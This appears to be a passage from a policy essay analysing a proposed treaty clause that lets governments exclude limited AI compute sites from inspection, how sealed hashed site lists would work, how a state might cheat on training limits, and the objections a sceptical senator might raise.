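1. The limit applies everywhere, including to military and intelligence agencies.
2. Each government may keep inspectors out of up to 20 sites, with at most 2,000 chips at any one site and 8,000 in total. A "chip" means 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.
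3. The head of government must sign each exclusion and tell the other parties how many chips it covers. It ends after two years unless renewed.
4. Inspectors count the chips before they go to an excluded site. The government gives the inspectors a sealed list of the sites' addresses, and reveals an address only when they ask to visit that place.
5. Inspectors may then measure the site's power and outside connections from its boundary. If they still have doubts, the host must offer other evidence about that site within 30 days. The host has the final say on entry.
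6. A panel of three may report that a government has exceeded its allowance or failed to offer evidence. A government that receives such a report cannot renew the exclusion concerned.

The sealed list is meant to prevent what Maridia did at the quarry. For each address, the government would add a long random number, calculate a fingerprint of the two together and hand over only the fingerprint. If inspectors later asked to visit that address, the government would reveal the address and the number so that they could check that the two produce the same fingerprint. Without the random number, a rival could calculate fingerprints for every building it suspected and see which ones were on the list. The limit of 20 addresses prevents a government from listing every data centre it owns.

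Suppose a government wants to complete a forbidden run in 90 days and needs 32,000 chips. If it put them all in one excluded building, they would draw 48 megawatts at a site where the clause allows 3. A meter at the boundary would reveal this quickly once inspectors knew where to go. If the government used a new building, satellites would have a fair chance of spotting it. The government could not claim that the building was excluded, because its address would not be on the list. It would have to offer managed access or openly break the agreement.

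A patient cheat would do better by using only its 8,000 permitted chips. It would reach the limit after a year, or after about five months under Scher and colleagues' more generous assumption about chip speed. The clause provides no way to detect this, since the chips are allowed to be there and to run all day. The rule on slow connections between sites would make the work harder, but the clause mainly delays cheating.

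A party trying to cheat might do best to smuggle in 32,000 uncounted chips and spread them over 32 ordinary buildings. Each building would draw only 1.5 megawatts, too little to stand out from above. Training across slow connections between the buildings would be difficult, but if engineers solved that problem, the other parties would have to depend on a whistleblower, an intercepted message or a discrepancy in a chip factory's records to detect the cheating.

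**A sceptical senator** would first ask whether Chinese inspectors could enter a classified American data centre. Under rule 5 they could not, unless the President agreed. The panel could not overrule him, but it could cause him to lose the exclusion, and she might try to strike out rule 6 for that reason. She could accept the sealed list more easily than a register that disclosed every military address at the start.

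She would then ask what the Pentagon has to give up. El Capitan would not fit within the allowance, and most of the capacity that Amazon plans to build for government customers would not fit either, if officials wanted to exclude it. Those machines would have to operate under managed access or sealed monitoring, and the Energy Department would have to persuade her that foreigners could learn nothing about nuclear weapons from either.

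She would also point out that hiding smuggled chips in small buildings is a better option for a secretive government than for one with a free press and a Congress that approves its budget. Supporters of the clause have no good answer to this. They could only reply that without an agreement, she would face the same hidden chips and have no right to inspect anything.

The negotiators could win over the Energy Department by raising the limit on training runs to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The allowance would then grow to 80,000 chips, and El Capitan would fit if they also raised the cap on a single site. But every company and government in the agreement could train with ten times as much compute.
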